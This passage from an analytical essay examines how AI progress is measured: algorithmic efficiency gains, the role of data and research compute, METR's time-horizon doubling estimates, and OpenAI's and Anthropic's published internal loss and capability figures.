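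Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this effect accounts for much of Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. A commenter objected that their fit includes models of many dates and sizes, so it should show if later models do no better than earlier ones with the same compute. In principle it should, but date and compute are closely linked in their data, which may have hidden the pattern.

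### Five orders of magnitude

The reconstruction's main weakness is how far it extends the lines. The LSTM runs stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure holds only if the lines stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, so a well-funded laboratory could afford larger runs to check this.

Small errors in the slopes produce very large errors in the total gain over that distance. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the lines still matching the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. The published total has already fallen from 6,930 in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference to 3,360 in the latest version. The shares are more stable, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance account for most of the gain in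 all of these variations.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Settings can matter a lot. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues made that change, but settings they did not try might narrow the gap.

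The ablations also covered only some of the innovations that developers use. A critic of Byrnes's post listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that they omit, including the Muon training rule. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper covers innovations only up to early 2023. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or roughly 30% a year.

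### Which gains grow with compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-dependent innovations, which bring most of their benefit in large training runs, from compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale. It puts the Transformer in the first group and estimates its gain from translation results in the original Transformer paper. One Transformer needed about 23 times less compute than an earlier system of similar quality, and a larger one needed about 52 times less. Gundlach and colleagues' lines give a gain of about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute. The two papers' estimates are fairly close, given that they use different tasks and different older systems.

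Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models similar to GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a summary by a member of the team, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent innovations. That figure probably understates the importance of compute-independent ones. If the Transformer, with a gain of 20 to 50 times, were the only compute-dependent innovation, a factor of 3.5 would be 24% to 29% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

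The classification is less certain than the experiments. It relies partly on which techniques appear only in large models, and developers may reserve a technique for large models simply because it saves memory. FlashAttention, one of the three compute-independent methods, does the same calculation while moving less data. It mainly speeds up training on the same chips, so it belongs under utilisation.

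Other studies suggest that the gain from mixture of experts also depends on scale, though Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates conflict, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the 88% share for scale-dependent changes is too low.

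Other gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites work which found that filtering out low-quality text before training helps small models, but that a model with enough compute does best with no filtering. The gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with compute, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward its successes, and a very small model might never solve a hard mathematics problem, however clever the method. Reinforcement learning has contributed much of the recent progress, but no one has measured how the saving from it changes with compute.

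### Better data as the explanation

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain credited to algorithms came from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference mainly to Qwen3's data, which contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and questions similar to those in benchmarks. Qwen3 was also trained on more text, and the extra compute this required explains some of the improvement.

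According to Millidge, two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories. This spending shows that developers value better data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge acknowledged that the argument came from experience rather than detailed evidence, and suggested testing it by training old and new methods on old and new data.

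Patel and Han ran a version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one openly published training recipe and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of the two gains combined.

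Patel and Han say the two improvements were mostly independent, because a model with a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Independent effects on scores don't imply that the compute savings multiply. Factors of 12 and 3.7 would multiply to 44, but Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57 times a year comes to about 15 over six years. When both single gains start from the 2019 combination, data accounts for most of the joint gain in either order, 92% if counted first and 52% if counted second.

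The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The tests use ordinary English, so knowledge of code or law may do little to raise a model's score. Programming tests might have shown the Pile to be a large improvement.

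Large models may benefit less from careful selection because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers must repeat it more often. Patel and Han add that many newer methods mattered because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable or within memory limits. Measuring savings in small models doesn't capture that benefit.

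Scale dependence explains Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate better than data does. They measured loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data should lower that kind of loss only slightly. Data is a better explanation for the faster rates based on benchmarks, since developers can buy or generate examples of the skills that benchmarks test. Ho of Epoch AI also notes that models have improved recently without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scaling up. But some studies tried to exclude models trained on the outputs of larger ones and still found rapid progress, so synthetic data probably isn't the full explanation either.

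DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter on Byrnes's post took this as evidence of large gains from methods alone, but Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations without DeepMind's data or the details of its methods.

Data and methods are also hard to separate in principle. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a model generates its own examples by attempting tasks, so a better method produces better data. Training tasks and the method that learns from them are also useless without each other.

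### The compute needed to find improvements

Researchers can need compute to find and test a new method, even one that works equally well at every scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations behind the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for each original paper's experiments. Nine innovations needed almost none, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and don't require training a whole model. For the others, compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The amount of compute a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

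Many of the innovations nevertheless needed little compute. The experiments behind the original Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed could perform in 11 hours. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run used, or with only eight H100s. Researchers might manage more than half if they designed their experiments around either limit.

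The Transformer shows that researchers don't always need a large computer to discover a scale-dependent method. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute but is already visible in tiny models. Methods that make small models worse but large ones better are much harder to find with little compute. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

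Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, which seem expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. All three used most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, such as scaling experiments and generating synthetic data. A model's final training run can therefore shrink while the cost of developing it rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

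DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that overcame a shortage of chips. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 31 million on more powerful chips and performed no better. But the two companies used different data and numerical precision, and DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier experiments. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company was held back by restrictions on advanced chips, not by a lack of money. Many of the methods it used, such as mixture of experts, also work best at scale.

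Companies that copy published ideas still need to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can learn from larger rivals. The Muon optimizer, which became prominent through the NanoGPT speedrun, is a better example of progress with little hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more researchers can make up for less compute. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of employees and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This large response implies that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

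The result reverses if useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could pay for, each run had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated response fell to about zero. Extra researchers would then achieve nothing without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is strong, because both rest on 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, but the near-zero estimate depends on measuring that number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on this question mixed, since researchers can already extrapolate from some very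 small experiments and might learn to do it better.

Davidson makes a similar point and adds that algorithmic progress did not slow as leading models grew, even though fewer full-scale experiments were possible. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, so they may be large enough to reveal scale-dependent gains. If so, experiments can be far smaller than the final training run but still have to grow with it.

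### Why hardware and algorithms improve together

Dependence on compute could also explain why algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in many fields. The economist Robin Hanson found this surprising in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, because large companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms. Plenty of other digital technologies have improved more slowly, so being digital doesn't seem to explain the similarity. Better software tools help both fields, but accounts of either don't usually give them much credit. Hanson favoured the idea that researchers always have more promising algorithms than they can test, and that faster computers let them try more.

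Hanson later added the possibility that people already know better algorithms with high fixed overhead, and adopt them once computers are powerful enough to make them worthwhile. Scale dependence in neural networks is similar. This later explanation doesn't require new discoveries as computers improve, whereas Hanson's original one does. Barnett's finding that half the innovations needed little compute is therefore some evidence against the original explanation but not the later one.

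Hanson also predicted that algorithms suited to parallel work would improve faster than others, because computers were by then gaining speed mainly through parallel processing. The Transformer fits this prediction well, since it can process all the tokens in a training text together, unlike the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues still found a large gap between the two when they counted operations rather than time, so parallel work is not the Transformer's only advantage. Mixed-integer solvers fit the prediction less well, because much of their gain came from avoiding branches that parallel processors could have explored.

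The similarity in rates may partly be a coincidence of averaging, because the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied improved at very different rates. Growing demand is another plausible common cause, because it funds both chip development and researchers. If demand is the cause, algorithms could keep improving after hardware stalled, as long as the money continued, whereas under Hanson's explanation they should slow down too. AI has not yet provided a clear test, because the industry's total computing power has kept growing even when some leading models used less training compute.

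## Whether AI capability itself doubles

Chips, training compute and algorithmic efficiency are inputs to AI progress, and each can double in a straightforward sense. People who say that AI's performance doubles usually mean the results, such as how well a model answers questions or writes software. That claim makes sense only on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning, and most measures of AI capability don't provide one.

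### What a scale needs

A chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second does twice as much arithmetic as one that performs 10¹⁵. The comparison works because zero means no arithmetic and every operation counts the same. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that temperatures in Celsius lack such a zero. A day at 2°C is not twice as hot as a day at 1°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

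Suppose a model's score on a mathematics exam rises from 60% to 80%. It gets a third more answers right and makes half as many mistakes, and its odds of a right answer are 2.7 times as high. All three descriptions are correct, but none measures how much better the model has become at mathematics.

Pretraining loss has a true zero, but no model can reach it, and nobody knows how close one can get. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is 8% lower than GPT-3.5's 0.99. If the lowest possible loss were 0.8, that drop would remove 42% of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss, and if it were 0.5, 16%.

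The ECI has no natural zero, so only the gaps between scores could be meaningful. Lewis argues that even the gaps depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would give different gaps between the models.

Elo ratings come closer to a scale on which doubling is meaningful, because they convert into odds of winning, which have a zero. Gaining 120 points doubles a player's odds against any opponent. But the best chess engines never lose to people, so this measure would make them infinitely better than people at chess.

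A time horizon is a length of time, so it can double. Whether capability doubles with it is another matter. According to a rule of thumb that the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. An invented series of models that gains ten points a year would then look like this:

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Gain in horizon over the year |
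|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 15 minutes | – |
| 1 | 140 | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 150 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 | 160 | 16 hours | 12 hours |

For the same models, the ECI rises linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially. Lewis argues that the two best-known graphs of AI progress differ in much the same way, and that neither has the right axis. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to task length, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been bigger than all earlier AI progress combined. That is hard to believe, but there is no reason to think the ECI's straight line is more correct.

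### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

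They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates instead. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, so with that β it would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour ones.

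A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

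The person in the comparison is also new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on problems in METR's own software.

### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. From GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it again in November with longer tasks.

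| Estimate | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 6.8 months (5.5–7.9) | 3.4 |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6 |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months (3.5–5.3) | 6.9 |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 |
| Popular claim about computers | 18 months | 1.59 |

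Even the longest doubling time in the 2025 interval is less than half of eighteen months. At the November rate, horizons double five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase. This doesn't mean AI is progressing five times as fast as computers, because the table compares the length of tasks with the speed of machines.

Part of the change in the estimated doubling time came from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 5.4 months and the new ones 4.3. The revision lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

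The newest models are the hardest to measure because they solve nearly every task. METR needs tasks that a model often fails in order to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a β of 0.86, a model that solves eight out of ten 30-hour tasks would have a horizon of 150 hours, but solving one more would raise it to about 380 hours.

Something like this happened with Opus 4.6, whose 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 80% horizon was on the existing trend, so the jump at 50% may have been partly noise. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

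The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off work to do it. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, illustrates the difficulty. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 had made that guess look far too low, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But in November Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. The task sets differ, so this is not a clean test, but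 the original guess has held up better than seemed likely in March.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. If every task really took a professional half as long, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the reanalysis counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. The published data aren't enough to determine whether it did.

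That reanalysis addresses only part of Witkin's earlier criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that the human sample was small and biased and that many of the tasks were unrealistic. All the original tasks can be scored automatically, and none involves working with others. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

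The November update also covered work that calls for judgment. Models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure performance at one time rather than its growth, so they don't show that judgment is improving more slowly, but the 3.6-month figure does not apply to judgment.

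### The speed-up and the measure that missed it

METR's shorter doubling times suggest that progress has sped up, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. A constant doubling time is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so growth in time horizons accelerates only when the doubling time gets shorter.

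For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. This is a better test than comparing how well the curves fit all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past data well even if it predicts poorly.

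On three of the measures, the straight line predicted poorly. Two lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish the new rate or show that the speed-up will continue.

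Within a few months in 2024, developers used much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began producing reasoning, and developers let them spend more computation on each answer. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up. The three measures that did show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

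Lewis also argues that because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the models. The ECI and time horizons might share this error. The concern applies less to time horizons, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take, not by how models score. But METR's January revision showed how much the choice of tasks can alter the trend.

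### Real work inside AI companies

Naam objected in November 2026 that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes real tasks for their own staff, and estimated that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The task lengths inferred from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI.

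Much of that gap may come from differences in the people used for comparison. If the companies' estimates assume an employee who knows the project, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers would reduce the gap to a factor of 2 to 8. METR had already warned that an eight-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work.

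An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible as written. The AI then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve with a β of 0.86, this cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a third. Naam tried to correct for such tasks, but a small error in the correction would change the 80% horizon a good deal.

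For the question of doubling, Naam's claim about growth is more important, since a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from the benchmarks predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task, and fitting METR's curve to them gives a rough check:

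| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. On these numbers, Naam is right about reliable work but only partly right about progress in general, because agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 19-month estimate is close to eighteen months only by coincidence, and it could be badly wrong, because the calculation treats all tasks in a band as the same length and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the data.

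In company data, success rates will rise more slowly than ability if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve. A change in the mix of tasks could also move the average, even if the agents stayed the same. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

### Why compute and time horizons have no fixed exchange rate

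A doubling of effective compute does not appear to produce a fixed number of doublings in time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is 3.3 doublings. When horizons doubled every seven months, they doubled 1.7 times a year, so each doubling took about two doublings of effective compute. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, each takes only about one doubling of effective compute.

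According to the same essay, physical compute and models' time horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Growth in horizons then sped up, although spending on compute did not grow faster. Even if the faster pace lasted only two years, horizons would be about ten times as long as on the old trend.

A simple calculation shows why the rate of doubling can change. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it, a model with a 1% chance of error at each step has about an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At half that error rate, it has the same chance of finishing 138. The horizon doubles whenever the error rate halves, but the compute needed to halve the error rate depends on how errors fall with scale, and it need not stay constant.

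Models can also learn to recover from mistakes, which lengthens the horizon without making each step more accurate. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1. The ability to recover may not show up in pretraining loss, so an estimate of effective compute based on loss could miss it.

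The rate also depends on the tasks. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects. The rates differed by about a factor of two even though the models came from much the same period and were built with the same growth in compute. Kwa and colleagues suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low for its easier problems, which would exaggerate growth on that benchmark.

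## What laboratories' internal records show about the causes

Outside researchers have had to estimate training compute from chip counts and capability from public benchmarks. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measure that AI companies normally keep secret, and Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. These records help show which input changed when progress sped up, although neither company published each model's training compute.

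### OpenAI's loss on its own code

OpenAI measures its models' pretraining loss on a sample of its own code that it excludes from training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and dropped below 0.8 in 2026. 凤凰网 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came within a few months. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the series for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 凤凰网, METR estimates the speed-up at between 4 and 10 times.

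The earlier line averages over a very uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years before. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model, which reached 0.876 in February 2025 and which GPT-5.5 later only matched.

Part of the improvement in the fast period therefore brought loss back to a level that OpenAI had already reached. If we count only the models that set a new record, loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The second rate is still almost four times the first, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

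### Why steady growth predicts a slowdown

In the simple scaling law, compute reduces only the part of the loss above the lowest possible value, L₀, and that part is proportional to 1/C^b. Here C can stand for effective compute, which also accounts for better methods. If C grows by the same factor g every year, the part above L₀ is multiplied by g^(−b) every year. This is a constant percentage reduction, so the yearly improvement in loss gets smaller.

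Suppose that the irreducible loss L₀ is 0.5, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and b is 0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers. If a model's loss starts at 0.90, it would fall by 0.077 in the first year, 0.062 in the second and 0.050 in the third. For loss to fall seven times faster, effective compute would have to grow far faster.

The next table uses the same exponent to convert METR's two slopes into yearly growth in effective compute, starting from a loss of 0.90. Nobody knows L₀, so the table gives three guesses. The last column covers the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

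| Assumed L₀ | Growth per year, slow period | Growth per year, fast period | Average per year, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 × | 25 × | 3 × |
| 0.5 | 1.8 × | 200 × | 5 × |
| 0.6 | 2.3 × | 2,700 × | 11 × |

These numbers are rough, because an exponent from small models trained on ordinary text may not apply to OpenAI's code, but the pattern is the same for every guess. Growth in the slow period is far below the usual industry estimates, which multiply a fivefold growth in compute by a threefold or larger gain from methods. Growth in the fast period is above almost any estimate, and the four-year average is fairly ordinary. This is roughly what one would expect if several years of progress had been delayed and then arrived at once.

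### Delayed research and unused compute

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) makes the more specific argument that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it had not been able to use before. gw criticises METR for leaving this argument out. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The slope in METR's chart also changes around March.

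The dates are at least possible, since gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four. gw says only that the account should be the default explanation until someone produces evidence against it, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

GPT-4.5 supports this reading. OpenAI showed with it in early 2025 that a bigger pretraining run could lower the loss. It then released a series of models with a higher loss because it was getting better returns from the later stages of training, so the flat stretch doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped working.

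Both explanations combine compute and methods, so we can't use them to determine how much of the fall came from each. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) asks for the chart that would help most, a plot of the same losses against training FLOP. More compute would explain the fall if the 2026 models lay on the curve through the older ones, but if they lay well below it, the explanation would have to be better methods or better data.

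### The test set and the tokenizer

Loss on a company's own code can also fall because the training data have become more like the test. A model that has read more code, or code in a more similar style, will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem and considers loss on code a poor measure of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do, given the text they were trained on. Patel and Han compared their small models on test questions instead of by loss for the same reason. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as choosing how much code to include.

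A result from Microsoft makes this less likely to explain the whole fall. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second developer, with its own training data, had therefore reached a loss well below the level where OpenAI's models stayed for three years. However, Microsoft has unusually close ties to OpenAI, so it is not an ideal independent check.

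The measurement may also have changed. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's series doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token. If the new tokens are longer, each one contains more text to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on the old tokens, and the apparent lack of progress since GPT-4 would be an improvement of about 0.05.

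An error of that kind would make progress in the early years look too slow. It would not create the steep drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. To allow fair comparisons, Microsoft suggests that companies report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the amount of text rather than by the number of tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. A small sample distorts the level of the losses more than the differences between them, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard passage raises the loss for all of them. It could still mislead if the sample happens to contain a lot of one kind of code that recent models have learned well.

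Developers can also change the loss without changing what the finished model can do. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan's examples include changing how quickly the training steps shrink at the end of pretraining, adding training objectives, and testing on text in a format the model is no longer tuned for. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company that wanted its model to look weaker could let the loss get worse and lose almost no business. Distortion is more of a concern for future figures than for the published series, because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, which would give them a reason to distort it.

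### Capability gained after pretraining

Kaplan, replying to Pachocki on 4 December 2026, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. 凤凰网 gives these values from the charts:

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
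|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Nearly all of that gain must have come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and from letting the models reason before they answer. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, not the most.

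The same comparison shows that pretraining also mattered. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without long reasoning, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If further reductions in loss had added points at the same rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, even though OpenAI also had over a year to improve its reinforcement learning.

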